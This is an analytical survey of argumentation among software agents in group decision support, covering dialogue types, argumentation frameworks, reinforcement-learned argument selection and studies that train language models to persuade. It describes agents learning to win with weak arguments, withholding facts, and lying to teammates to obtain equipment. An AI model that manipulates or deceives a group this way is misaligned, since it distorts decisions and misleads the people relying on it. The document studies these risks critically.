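# Competitive argument and cooperative deliberation in multi-agent group decisions

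## Group decisions made by arguing agents

A group decision support system is software that helps a group choose among alternatives. A company board might use one to pick a supplier, or a hospital committee to rank equipment requests. Researchers began building such systems in the 1980s. Many later designs serve members who cannot meet at one place and time. These designs give each member a software agent, a program that stores the member's preferences and exchanges messages with the other members' agents. The agents look for a proposal that the whole group could accept and report who supports what, and why, but the members make the final decision.

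In many of these systems the agents argue. For example, Marreiros, Novais and colleagues designed simulated group members that reason with incomplete information and try to convince one another of the best alternative. Older agents choose from a short list of stock sentences, 18 in the experiments that Carneiro, Martinho and colleagues (2018) reported in *Dynamic Argumentation in UbiGDSS* (a UbiGDSS is a group decision support system that members can use anywhere). Newer agents are language models that write their own arguments. Carneiro, Martinho and colleagues (2016) acknowledged in *Intelligent negotiation model for ubiquitous group decision scenarios* that organisations had not taken up the older argumentation systems, so what we know about them comes mostly from simulations and small experiments.

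### Why agents argue instead of only voting

Voting would be simpler than arguing, since each agent would only have to name an alternative and the program would count the votes. But a ballot conveys little information. In the simple voting protocol of *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), language-model agents see a list of candidate solutions and must reply with only the number of one of them. Because the agents don't give their reasons, a choice made for a bad reason counts as much as one made for a good reason.

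Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2004), in *Argumentation-based negotiation*, set out the case for exchanging reasons. Preferences often rest on beliefs that can be false. A buyer may value a brand of car because she thinks it is safe. If she is wrong, her rating misstates what she would gain from the car, and a vote will carry the mistake into the outcome. Someone who hears her reason can correct it. Exchanging reasons also saves effort. In another of their examples, a trade union that wants shorter working hours refuses a pension plan. Management hears only the refusal and drafts a different pension plan, but it could have worked on hours if the union had given its reason. Some people also have no settled preference until they hear the arguments. But Rahwan and colleagues also allow threats and promises as moves, and a manager who threatens to fire people can change their answer without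 telling them anything about the proposal's merits.

Discussion can also produce an option that no agent proposed at the start. *AgentSpec* (2026) describes three agents deciding how to hand over a late delivery. One wanted to leave the order at the door to save time, and two wanted to hand it to the customer to avoid complaints. A vote at that point would have ended 2–1. After two rounds of discussion, all three backed a new option, knocking. This is a single example, and the agents' agreement doesn't prove that knocking was better. One agent had also changed its answer in the first round when it saw that the other two disagreed, which looks more like deference to a majority than a response to a reason.

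In *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, Black and Bentley (2011) used a simulation to systematically compare two procedures by which two agents with a shared goal could agree on an action. A random generator produced arguments for and against the possible actions, gave half to each agent, and gave each agent its own ranking of the values the arguments appealed to. In one procedure, the agents exchanged arguments. In the other, they looked for an action that both already found agreeable, without exchanging arguments. An outcome scored 3 if both agents would still accept it given all the arguments pooled, 2 if only one would, 1 if neither would, and 0 if they reached no agreement. Over 1,000 runs for each combination of the numbers of arguments, values and actions, exchanging arguments did better in every combination.

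The result is clear, but the design contributed to it. Decisions score better if they still hold once the agents' arguments are pooled, and only one of the two procedures pools arguments. When the silent procedure left several actions open, Black and Bentley gave it the score of the worst one. The agents also shared a goal, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when agents try to beat each other.

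### Persuasion, negotiation and deliberation

"Arguing" covers several activities. In 1995 the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues by the situation in which they begin, by what each participant wants, and by what the dialogue as a whole is for. Walton, in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, restates the scheme. Three of its types matter most for group decisions:

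| Type | Starting situation | Aim of each participant | Aim of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflict of opinions | Persuade the other party | Resolve or clarify the issue |
| Negotiation | Conflict of interests | Get what one most wants | A settlement both can live with |
| Deliberation | A practical choice | Coordinate goals and actions | Decide on the best available course of action |

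In a persuasion dialogue, each side starts with a thesis and offers only information that helps to prove it or weaken the other side's. Negotiation is about dividing something scarce, such as money or time. In a deliberation dialogue, nobody starts with a thesis, and proposals come up during the discussion. Participants have to be willing to share both their preferences and what they know, and the best proposal for the group may not be anyone's favourite.

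The difference between persuasion and deliberation can change the decision even when the facts and the people stay the same. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton, 2013) shows this with three academics choosing a restaurant. Harry wants Thai food, George wants good food as cheaply as possible, and Jane wants good food that is healthy. In the persuasion version, Harry proposes the Thai restaurant and answers the others' objections. The food is good and healthy, and with the cab fare the evening costs $25 a head, the same as at the Italian restaurant. George and Jane give in because Harry has satisfied each one's private test.

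In the deliberation version, the three first work out what they want from the evening as a group. They settle on good food, atmosphere, wine and a short journey, and go to the Italian restaurant. The best option in persuasion is the one that is best for the person being persuaded, while in deliberation it is the one that is best for the group. The example is invented, so it shows only that the two can differ. Atkinson and colleagues also remark that Harry may be making a strategic move when he brings up wine, which rules out the fast-food place that George likes.

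Real conversations shift between types of dialogue. Walton notes that when one deliberating agent asks another to justify a proposal, the reply is a small persuasion dialogue inside the larger deliberation. So an observer cannot tell from a transcript full of objections and rebuttals whether the participants are trying to win.

### Argumentation frameworks

To draw a conclusion from such an exchange, a program needs a rule for deciding which arguments to accept. The usual starting point is a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, who ignored the content of arguments and considered only which arguments attack which others. An argumentation framework is a pair (X, R), where X is a set of arguments and R is the set of ordered pairs (a, b) of those arguments such that a attacks b.

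Suppose a group is discussing a car:

- c: "We should buy this model, because its maker has the best assistance service."
- b: "The service ratings cover only older models."
- a: "A magazine has since rated the service for the newest models, and the maker still came first."

Here X = {a, b, c} and R = {(a, b), (b, c)}. One common way to find the acceptable arguments is to compute what Dung called the grounded extension. *Rashomon Memory* (2026), which describes a memory system for language-model agents, gives the procedure: start with every argument that has no attacker, add any argument if those already in the set attack all of its attackers, and repeat until nothing changes. Nothing attacks a, so a goes in. The only attacker of c is b, and a attacks b, so c goes in too. The process then stops with {a, c}, and the group may rely on c because a defends it.

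Without argument a, nothing attacks b, so b is accepted and c is rejected, which reverses the result. An agent that knows a can therefore change the result without lying, by withholding a.

The method is less useful when arguments attack each other. "Buy A" and "buy B" exclude each other, so both are attacked and the grounded extension is empty. The same happens when three proposals all attack one another, which is why the agents in *Rashomon Memory* are instructed to attack only for a reason that bears on the question. One remedy is the value-based framework, which labels each argument with the value it serves and adds each agent's ranking of the values. An attack then fails for an agent who ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. For example, a member who ranks fuel economy above price can accept that a car is expensive and still want it.

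Two members can thus agree on every argument and every attack and still reach different conclusions. In *Disagree and Commit*, Kampik and Nieves (2025) use both kinds of framework to measure how much agents agree, taking the minimum, mean or median degree of agreement. They start from the idea that people often commit to a decision based on partial agreement.

### The dispute over rivalry

In competitive argumentation, an agent earns a reward when its own position prevails. In cooperative deliberation, the agents share the aim of finding the best decision for the group. Designers have built both kinds of system, and some early systems allowed for either. *A computational approach for argumentative discourse in multi-agent decision making environments* (Karacapilidis and Papadias, 1998) describes its system as suited to cooperative or non-cooperative discussion.

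The case for rivalry is that an opponent has a reason to look for flaws that a friend may not bother to find. *Perspectra* (2025), a study of people developing research ideas with several expert agents, cites argumentation theory to claim that confronting opposing viewpoints strengthens reasoning and improves judgment. One participant was interested in why an agent had rebutted a point, and worked the reason into the final proposal. This benefit came from hearing disagreement, and does not show that the agents would have done better if they had been rewarded for winning.

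However, agents rewarded for persuading others may stop looking for good solutions. An agent whose reward depends on the group choosing car A gains nothing by mentioning a better car and loses by admitting a fault in A, but it gains by learning which arguments persuade its listeners. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Improve the Argument Selection Effectiveness*, Monteserin and Amandi built an agent that learns from experience which arguments to use in a negotiation, and they measured how well those arguments persuade. *The Hunger Game Debate (2025)*, which studies over-competition among language-model agents, uses an extreme form of this incentive. The agents read that the discussion is a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser will be removed from the platform.

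Cooperating agents can still criticize each other's ideas. *Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation* (2025) models deliberation as a cooperative game in which agents may counter, refine or enhance an argument, and the payoff depends on what each contributes. Ordering agents to disagree does not reliably help. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites work by Wang and colleagues that found slightly lower accuracy when prompts required the agents to hold divergent views. According to the review, a search for consensus can also stall if the agents cannot agree unanimously. The choice between competition and cooperation therefore depends on whether rewarding agents for winning brings out criticism that agents with a common aim would miss, and whether that criticism is worth the concealment that comes with competition.

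In a 2016 paper on group decisions in organisations, Carneiro and colleagues propose agents that mix competition and collaboration. They argue that fully competitive agents make little sense among employees who all want a good decision for the firm. Fully collaborative agents would lose something useful about meetings, where people bring in new knowledge as they defend the alternative they believe in. They suggest that the mixture may need several of Walton's dialogue types at once or a new one. They base this on how people behave in meetings and do not test it against the alternatives. Their advocate defends an alternative out of conviction and stops once somebody shows that another is more beneficial, which an agent rewarded for winning has no reason to do.

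### Neutral decisions and two kinds of question

These designs should be judged partly by whether they produce neutral decisions. A neutral decision does not depend on which member has the more skilful advocate, and it favours no member beyond what the agreed standard allows. One can test the first requirement by swapping the advocates among the members, keeping the members' preferences and the facts the same, and seeing whether the decision changes. The second is close to the condition that Atkinson and colleagues place on deliberation, that no participant's desires should have pre-eminence.

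A good group decision needs more than neutrality. A group that draws its decision from a hat is not swayed by any advocate, but it may end up with the option that everyone likes least. What else a decision needs depends on the question. If the question has a correct answer, such as which of two cars uses less fuel, the measure is accuracy. Questions that set one person's preferences against another's, such as whether fuel economy matters more than price, have no correct answer. Decisions on these can be judged by how well the members fare (welfare) and how evenly the benefits fall (fairness). An experiment in which arguing agents score higher on mathematics problems is evidence about accuracy, but it provides little evidence about whether the same agents would divide a budget fairly.

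Most practical decisions involve both questions of fact and questions of preference. Atkinson and colleagues treat the features of a restaurant as objective, but hold that people may reasonably continue to disagree about how desirable those features are. An advocate can do damage by misleading the group about the facts or by getting one member's tastes to count for more than another's.

### Four members and four cars

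The car purchase in Carneiro and colleagues' 2018 paper shows how hard it can be to say which option is "best for all". Four people played the board of an organisation that was going to buy 300 cars of one model. Each rated four models on sliders from 0 to 100, which the paper reports as numbers between 0 and 1. Carneiro and colleagues did not set out to judge the decision's quality, so this report calculates the last three columns below from the participants' ratings.

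| Car | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Sum | Product | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 2.78 | 0.221 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 2.83 | 0.239 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.10 | 0.038 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

D is excluded on any reasonable standard, since every member ranked it last. It was the cheapest car, and all four members had rated price at 0.90 or higher, but it was also the only petrol car, and all four wanted diesel.

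Whether A or B is better depends on the standard. B has the higher total satisfaction, measured by the sum. B also has the higher product, another measure economists use, which falls sharply when any single member is very unhappy. A is better for the member who fares worst. That is member 3 in both cases, with 0.57 under A and 0.55 under B, a gap of two notches on a slide bar. In a vote, A is the first choice of two members, and B and C of one each, but the members split two against two when choosing only between A and B.

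Even the verdict for the worst-off member depends on the assumption that all members use the rating scale in the same way. Member 3 rated every car low, giving the favourite only 0.57. Member 3 may really be less happy than the others with any of these cars, or may just rate more strictly. If each member's ratings are rescaled so that the least-liked car gets 0 and the favourite gets 1, the lowest rating becomes 0.75 for A and 0.83 for B, and B leads on all three standards.

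The decision also depends on facts. Member 2 preferred C and gave price the highest possible importance. C costs €1,907 less than B but uses one litre more per 100 kilometres. One member said each car would cover about 3,000 kilometres a month. At that rate, B would save 1,800 litres over five years, which would make up the difference in price if diesel costs more than about €1.06 a litre. If member 2 preferred C because it was the cheapest diesel car, an agent that pointed this out would be correcting a mistake. But the group can't use a calculation like this to decide whether member 3's two notches should outweigh member 4's eight.

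The agents in the experiment settled on B in one run and on A in another, and without a stated standard nobody can say which run went better. The group would also do well to choose its standard before the arguing starts, because advocates who can choose it afterwards will pick one that favors their option. An advocate for A will judge the options by how the worst-off member fares, while an advocate for B will judge them by the group's total.

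## How agents learn which arguments persuade

An advocate for car B can learn which arguments work on its own, by trying them on listeners and keeping track of which ones make the listeners give in. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. What it learns depends on what its designer decided to reward.

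### The learning loop

In each dialogue, the agent observes the situation, picks an argument and sees whether the other side yields. It then updates its estimate of how well that argument works. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the listener accepts the argument and 0 otherwise, and the agent applies this rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one dialogue can move the estimate.

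Suppose the advocate for B has two arguments to use on people leaning towards C. The fuel argument, that B's diesel savings can make up for its higher price, is sound. The popularity argument, that most companies buy B, is weak. Listeners accept the fuel argument one time in four, because few of them follow the calculation, and the popularity argument three times in four. The agent starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each, uses α = 0.5, and always picks the argument with the higher estimate. It happens to begin with the fuel argument.

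| Dialogue | Argument used | Listener | Reward | Fuel estimate afterwards | Popularity estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fuel | Rejects | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Popularity | Accepts | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Popularity | Rejects | 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Popularity | Accepts | 1 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

After the first dialogue, for example, the fuel estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.25. The agent then drops the sound argument and keeps using the weak one, even after a listener rejects it.

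A single rejection is weak evidence, so designers usually make the agent try a lower-rated argument now and then. This keeps the agent from dropping an argument because of bad luck, but it wouldn't lead the agent to prefer the fuel argument here. Over many dialogues, the two estimates would move towards the true acceptance rates, 0.25 and 0.75, and the agent would correctly rate the popularity argument as more persuasive. The rule doesn't account for whether an argument is sound, so what the agent learns depends on its listeners. If they checked the arguments carefully and accepted the fuel argument more often, the same rule would teach the agent to use it.

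### Learning from negotiations and dialogue games

*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Improve the Argument Selection Effectiveness*, by Monteserin and Amandi, describes an agent that learns which arguments to use in a negotiation. The agent can appeal to reasons, promise a reward or make a threat. It chooses based on how much it trusts the other agent, which of the two has authority, how urgent the matter is and how much it would gain from an agreement. An argument succeeds if the opponent accepts it or fails to rebut it, or if the negotiation ends in agreement.

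For each kind of argument, the agent records two numbers. Support is the share of all its arguments that were of this kind, and confidence is the share of those that succeeded. If 10 of its 50 arguments were threats and 6 of the threats worked, support is 0.2 and confidence is 0.6. The agent keeps these records at several levels of detail, from threats in general to threats against one opponent in one type of situation, so it can use the general records when it meets a new opponent. To choose an argument, it multiplies each record's support by its confidence to get a preference level, averages the levels of all the records that fit the situation, and picks the argument with the highest average.

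This formula makes the agent lean towards arguments it has already used a lot. Multiplying the two numbers cancels out how often the agent used the argument, leaving its successes divided by the total number of arguments of any kind. The threats score 6/50, or 0.12. If 30 of the other arguments had been appeals and 12 had worked, appeals would score 12/50, or 0.24, even though only 40% of them succeeded, compared with 60% of the threats.

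Monteserin and Amandi had a learning agent negotiate with nine simulated opponents over 100 rounds, and the share of its arguments that succeeded rose from 0% to over 70%. An agent with fixed rules for choosing arguments stayed between 30% and 45%. When new opponents replaced the old ones every ten rounds, the learning agent improved more slowly but still did better than the fixed-rule agent.

The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the agreement. The agent observes its own gain as part of the situation, but the opponent's gain is included in neither the situation nor the reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent refuses a request but then gives in to a threat, and the program records a success for threats in that kind of situation. The reward would have been the same if a good reason had won the same agreement.

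Many dialogues take several moves to win, and the agent has to work out which earlier moves helped. One method, Q-learning, replaces the reward in the update rule with the reward plus γ times the highest estimate among the moves available next, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. A move that leads to a strong position then gets a high estimate even if it earns no immediate reward.

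*Reinforcement Learning for Argumentation* (Alahmari, 2020) used Q-learning to train an agent to play a game on a graph of arguments that attack each other. The agent improved against several fixed opponents, including one that moved at random, but what it learned did not transfer to other graphs. Alahmari then trained the agent to debate capital punishment in a game with fuller arguments, rewarding it for winning in as few moves as possible. It again outperformed its opponents, which followed hand-written strategies. By using argument patterns and types of evidence that recur across topics, it could also draw on the capital punishment debates to learn faster in a debate about Brexit.

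An agent rewarded for short wins has no reason to mention anything it doesn't need to win, even if the group needs it to decide well. Alahmari later added rewards for coherence and relevance, so an agent earned less if it contradicted itself or changed the subject. These rewards improve the conversation, but an agent can still argue coherently, relevantly and briefly for the wrong policy.

The agents in Rach (2021), *Towards Flexible Argumentation with Conversational Agents*, learned by playing against each other, so they needed no example conversations or ready-made opponents. Rach also built a system that takes its reward directly from people. An animated character presents an argument with an angry, happy or sad expression, the user clicks "convincing", "neutral" or "not convincing", and the system adjusts its strategy in response. In simulations its effectiveness kept rising even when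 the feedback was very noisy. This reward measures whether listeners say they are convinced, which is closer to persuasion than winning a game is. But it is no better at measuring whether a decision is good, since people can find a bad argument convincing, especially when it is presented with the right facial expression.

Most of this evidence comes from programs arguing with other programs. In their survey *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement-learning studies mostly use simulations in simple environments, and they called the lack of user studies a crucial gap. A 70% success rate against simulated opponents therefore shows that the learning rule works, but it is weak evidence of how many people the agent would persuade.

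### Choosing arguments by several criteria

An agent can also have goals other than winning. In *Multi-Criteria Argument Selection In Persuasion Dialogues*, van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues (2011) let the designer list an agent's goals and break each one down into things the agent can measure. A teaching agent might have the goals of being persuasive and friendly. Being friendly could mean attacking few of the student's arguments and reusing premises the student has already stated, while being persuasive could mean appealing to the values the student ranks highest.

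The designer doesn't have to put numbers on these criteria, and can either state that one matters more than another or leave the question open. The agent then constructs arguments about which argument to use, and decides which of them to accept using the kind of framework described earlier. In the paper's example, an agent wants to avoid aggression and to be acceptable to its audience. Argument A attacks a premise of the audience's case, while argument B only points out an exception to one of its rules. Attacking a premise counts as more aggressive, and the two arguments seem equally acceptable, so the agent favours B. The agent can explain this choice to a user more easily than it could explain a calculation, but the method sometimes cannot rank two arguments.

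A designer could use the formalism to add "helps the group see the facts" as a criterion, and even rank it above all the others. The criteria in the worked example all concern the audience's comfort or how likely it is to agree. Van der Weide and colleagues also mention that a malicious agent might prefer the arguments that take its audience longest to process. They did not test the method in an experiment. The agent does not learn, so its choices are only as good as the criteria it starts with.

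### Opponent models

Some of these criteria require the agent to know its audience. An opponent model is an estimate of what the other side believes and values, and how it will respond. The ability to reason about other minds this way is called theory of mind, and *BEDA* (2025), a paper on strategic dialogue, describes it as a common approach to modelling opponents in games such as poker and bridge. In the car example, an agent that knows a member cares more about fuel economy than price can lead with litres per 100 kilometres. Without an opponent model, it would have to learn that preference from rejections.

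Formal argumentation theory might seem a natural source for such a model, because it computes which arguments a reasonable person should accept. Rosenfeld and Kraus (2016), in *Providing Arguments in Discussions*, tested this in a series of experiments with more than 1,000 people. In one experiment, participants read six short conversations and chose what they would say next. One conversation was about buying an SUV. The participant's character had proposed it, and the character's spouse had objected that it was too expensive. There were four possible replies:

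- Good loan programmes are available.
- Interest rates on car loans will be high.
- SUVs are very safe.
- Taxes on SUVs are high.

The most popular reply was the loan, which 37% of people chose. It is the only one of the four replies that is unacceptable in the argumentation framework, because the argument about interest rates attacks it and nothing attacks that argument. Across all six conversations, predicting that people would choose an acceptable argument gave an expected accuracy of 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing and 43% for always predicting the most popular reply.

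The theory was designed to determine which arguments survive, but the participants were choosing arguments that helped their side. They were playing someone who wanted to buy an SUV, and two of the three acceptable replies, high interest and high taxes, are reasons not to buy one. Someone defending the purchase has good reason to answer the objection about cost by suggesting a loan and to leave out the interest. But in real conversations, 22% of speakers also broke a much weaker rule, that a speaker's own arguments should not contradict each other.

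Machine learning did much better. Rosenfeld and Kraus trained programs on features such as the speaker's apparent position, the last few arguments, and how closely each possible argument related to the last one. In phone conversations about capital punishment, with 30 arguments to choose from, the speaker's next argument was among the program's top three guesses in 71% to 76% of cases. The results were similar for trial by jury and flu vaccination. Guessing the arguments closest to the current point, with no training, was right 57% of the time on average. Learning how somebody argued about other topics helped far less, and the top three guesses on a new topic were right only 12% of the time.

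These figures measure whether the program can predict what a person will say, not what would change that person's mind. Rosenfeld and Kraus left persuasion to future work. They wanted to build an assistant that suggests arguments to someone in a discussion, and they tried nine versions, each in 17 online chats about flu vaccination. The best version suggested two predicted arguments and one closely related to the last point, and had an acceptance rate of 62%. An assistant that suggested formally acceptable arguments got 11%, about the same as random suggestions.

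An assistant that learned from these acceptance rates would increasingly suggest arguments its user was already likely to make. The version designed to add something new by offering arguments far from the current point had an acceptance rate of 3%. Rosenfeld and Kraus did not assess how good the suggested arguments were, so it is unclear whether the unpopular ones were useless or only unfamiliar.

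### Language models rewarded for changing minds

A language model writes its own arguments, so it can learn a way of arguing instead of choosing from a list. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, trained small language models to persuade other language models and gave the persuaders an opponent model. Before each turn, the persuader lists claims against its position. A separate program reads the conversation and predicts how strongly the listener agrees with each claim. The persuader receives these predictions and can direct its argument at the objections the listener holds.

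To compute the reward, the listener rates the claim and its opposite from 0 to 4, and the program combines the ratings into an agreement score:

score = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8

If the score rises, the reward is the rise divided by the largest rise still possible. For example, a listener who rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3 has a score of 0.25. If both ratings become 2, the score rises to 0.5 and the persuader earns 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. For the same rise from 0.75 to 1, it earns 0.25 / 0.25, or 1, the maximum. The formula therefore favours fully convincing a listener who already half agrees. Some additional rewards concern format and writing quality, but none depends on whether the claim is true. If the persuader had to argue for the opposite claim, the same formula would reward it for moving the listener the other way.

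The listeners initially opposed the claims, which were on controversial topics, and each side took three turns. The table gives the average rise in the agreement score, in percentage points, across three listeners and three sets of topics.

| Persuader (3 billion parameters) | Before training | After reinforcement learning | With the opponent model as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 11.8 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
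| Llama 3.2 | 12.4 | 21.8 | 24.4 |

GPT-4o, a far larger model that was only prompted to persuade, averaged 12.5. Because GPT-4o is now an old model, the comparison shows what training can add to a small model, but not how persuasive the best models are.

Some individual results were worse than the averages suggest. Both persuaders trained against a single listener, a larger Qwen model. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen persuader did worse than before against a Phi-4 listener on all three sets of topics. The opponent model reversed most of that loss but made the same persuader slightly less effective against a Llama listener. Some of what a persuader learns is therefore specific to the weaknesses of the listener it trained against. A group that used many different models as judges or members' agents might be harder to exploit, though the experiment did not test groups.

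*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its training method on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics. In this theory, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and decides in advance how its reports will depend on the truth. The receiver knows this rule, updates its beliefs correctly and acts in its own interest. Even so, the sender can gain by revealing only part of what it knows.

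Suppose a member will back car B only if it is at least 50% likely to be reliable, and starts out thinking the chance is 30%. If the advocate always reveals the truth, the member backs B 30% of the time. Suppose the advocate instead recommends B whenever it is reliable and in three out of seven cases when it isn't. The advocate then recommends B 60% of the time, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. B is reliable in half of those cases, which is just enough for the member to back it after every recommendation, so the advocate succeeds twice as often even though the member makes no mistakes in reasoning.

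In Cheng and You's version, both sides are language models. The receiver's payoff depends on how well its stance fits the truth. The sender's payoff depends only on how close the receiver's final stance is to the sender's target, whether or not that stance fits the truth. After reinforcement learning, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters achieved persuasion gains comparable to those of much larger models, and the gains carried over to other receivers.

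Cheng and You also asked 45 people to review 149 conversations, and the reviewers mostly found the receiver's changes of opinion reasonable in direction and size. This gives some support for using a language model as a stand-in for a human listener, but it doesn't show that the trained sender would persuade the reviewers themselves.

### Learning about teammates

Agents can also build this kind of model to work together. In *On the Benefits of Argumentation-derived Evidence in Learning Policies*, Emele, Norman and colleagues simulated a team in which one agent needs equipment for a plan and four others can provide it. Each provider has private rules about what it may lend, depending on the purpose, place and day. One rule might forbid lending a screwdriver to someone who wants to hang a picture.

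If a provider refuses to lend a screwdriver without giving a reason, the agent that asked can't tell whether a rule forbids the loan or no screwdriver is available. The agent can ask why, and the provider can cite a rule, say it has none available, or decline to explain. The provider can also offer a hammer instead, which shows that it has one and that no rule forbids lending it.

Emele and colleagues compared agents that learned from these exchanges with agents that saw only whether the provider agreed. They used three learning methods and a simple table of past outcomes. With the best method, which learns rules, the agent classified 94.1% of the providers' policies correctly after 3,000 tasks with the explanations and 78.7% without them. After 6,000 tasks, the figures were 99.2% and 90.6%. Explanations helped with every method. The providers never gave false reasons, so the experiment doesn't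 show how well the agent would learn from teammates who lie.

Here, the agent succeeds if its beliefs about its teammates are true, whereas the persuaders succeeded if the listener gave in. Accurate beliefs should help the team, because the agent can ask the right teammate or plan around a hammer from the start, but Emele and colleagues did not measure whether the resulting plans were better.

Models of other agents are also expected to help agents argue more effectively, but they could help agents deceive as well. An agent that wants a screwdriver to hang pictures, and knows that a provider won't lend one for that purpose, can ask someone else or falsely claim that it wants to repair a chair. Both choices rely on the same accurate model, and an agent rewarded only for getting the screwdriver has no reason to prefer the honest one.

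## What selecting for persuasiveness does to the decision

An agent that has learned which arguments persuade can harm a group's decision in two ways. It can win with a worse argument, as when the advocate for car B says that most companies buy B and leaves out the fuel calculation. It can also put its effort into defending an alternative the group already knows instead of looking for a better one. Other members can check the popularity argument and reject it, but they can't consider a fifth car if no agent ever looked for one.

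Two small models with invented numbers show what the size of each harm depends on.

### Keeping the most persuasive argument

Suppose an advocate drafts ten arguments and sends the one it expects to be most persuasive. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, compares this to having a team of speechwriters and giving whichever speech is likely to move the audience most.

Each draft has a quality score Q, which is how much it would help the group decide well, and a rhetoric score R, which covers everything else that makes it persuasive. Its persuasiveness is Q + R. Both scores are normally distributed with mean 0. Q has a standard deviation of 1 and R has a standard deviation of s, so when s = 3, rhetoric varies three times as much as quality.

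The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. How much of the winner's lead is quality depends on c, the covariance of quality and rhetoric, which is negative if the better drafts tend to have weaker rhetoric:

expected quality of the winner = 1.54 × (1 + c) / √(1 + s² + 2c)

| Spread of rhetoric (s) | Covariance (c) | Expected quality of the winner |
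|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.63 |

A draft picked at random has an expected quality of 0. When quality and rhetoric are independent, choosing the most persuasive draft improves on this, because a draft's quality is part of what makes it persuasive, but the gain is much smaller than from choosing the best draft. At s = 3, about two thirds of the possible gain is lost.

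Selection makes the argument worse than a random one only if c is below −1. Because quality has a variance of 1, c is the average change in rhetoric for each additional point of quality. When c is below −1, an argument one point lower in quality is therefore, on average, more than one point higher in rhetoric. The fuel and popularity arguments fit this pattern, since the sound one needed a calculation that few listeners followed and the weak one needed none. The covariance c cannot be larger in size than s, so the drafts must also vary more in rhetoric than in quality.

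Writing more drafts magnifies the effect, whether it is positive or negative. With twenty drafts, 1.54 becomes 1.87, so the 0.49 in the table rises to 0.59 and the −0.63 falls to −0.76.

Selection can also make a decision less neutral while it improves the arguments. Suppose two members have equally good cases, but one advocate sends its only draft and the other sends the most persuasive of ten. With s = 3 and c = 0, the second advocate's argument is on average 4.87 points more persuasive, but only 0.49 of those points, about a tenth, come from higher quality. The member whose agent can write more drafts therefore gets a large advantage that is mostly unrelated to the merits.

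### Dividing effort between search and presentation

Now suppose an agent has ten hours. Each hour, it can examine one more alternative or work on presenting the best one it has found so far. As before, the quality of the alternatives has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each hour of presentation adds b to the proposal's persuasiveness, and the agent's reward is the proposal's quality plus this added persuasiveness.

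On average, each further alternative improves the best one found by less than the previous one did. The second raises its quality by 0.56, the third by 0.28, the fourth by 0.18 and the tenth by 0.05. The agent keeps searching while the next alternative would add more than b, then starts polishing.

| Value of an hour of presentation (b) | Alternatives examined | Hours of presentation | Expected quality of the proposal |
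|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 4 | 1.27 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 7 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 8 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 9 | 0.00 |

This can happen without the agent saying anything false. At b = 0.2, the group gets an honest, accurate and well-presented case for the best of three alternatives.

The model undervalues presentation in one respect, since a group may reject a good proposal that it doesn't understand, and some of those hours would be useful for explaining it. The model also assumes that the tenth hour of polish is worth as much as the first. Unlike the agent in the model, an advocate for car B can't change its proposal, so it would spend all ten hours on presentation, however little each one is worth.

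Experiments on persuasion almost always give the speaker a position to defend, so they provide little evidence about how much selecting for persuasiveness reduces the search for answers. They provide much more evidence about how it changes the arguments.

### Selecting replies in political conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested the selection model most directly, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They measured agreement with a stated position on a 100-point scale and compared it with that of people who had no persuasive conversation. They also used software, checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

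In some conditions, the language model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the person's opinion most, and the person saw only that one. With open models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With commercial models, the persuasive effect rose less, by about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be because these models' replies vary less. In the selection model, too, an advocate gains nothing by choosing among drafts that are all alike.

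Accuracy fell more when the researchers told a model to rely on facts and evidence, the most persuasive of the eight strategies they tried. With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. So the listener heard roughly 15 accurate claims and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones, compared with at most about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate under the other instructions. Whether the listener ends up better informed depends on whether they can tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

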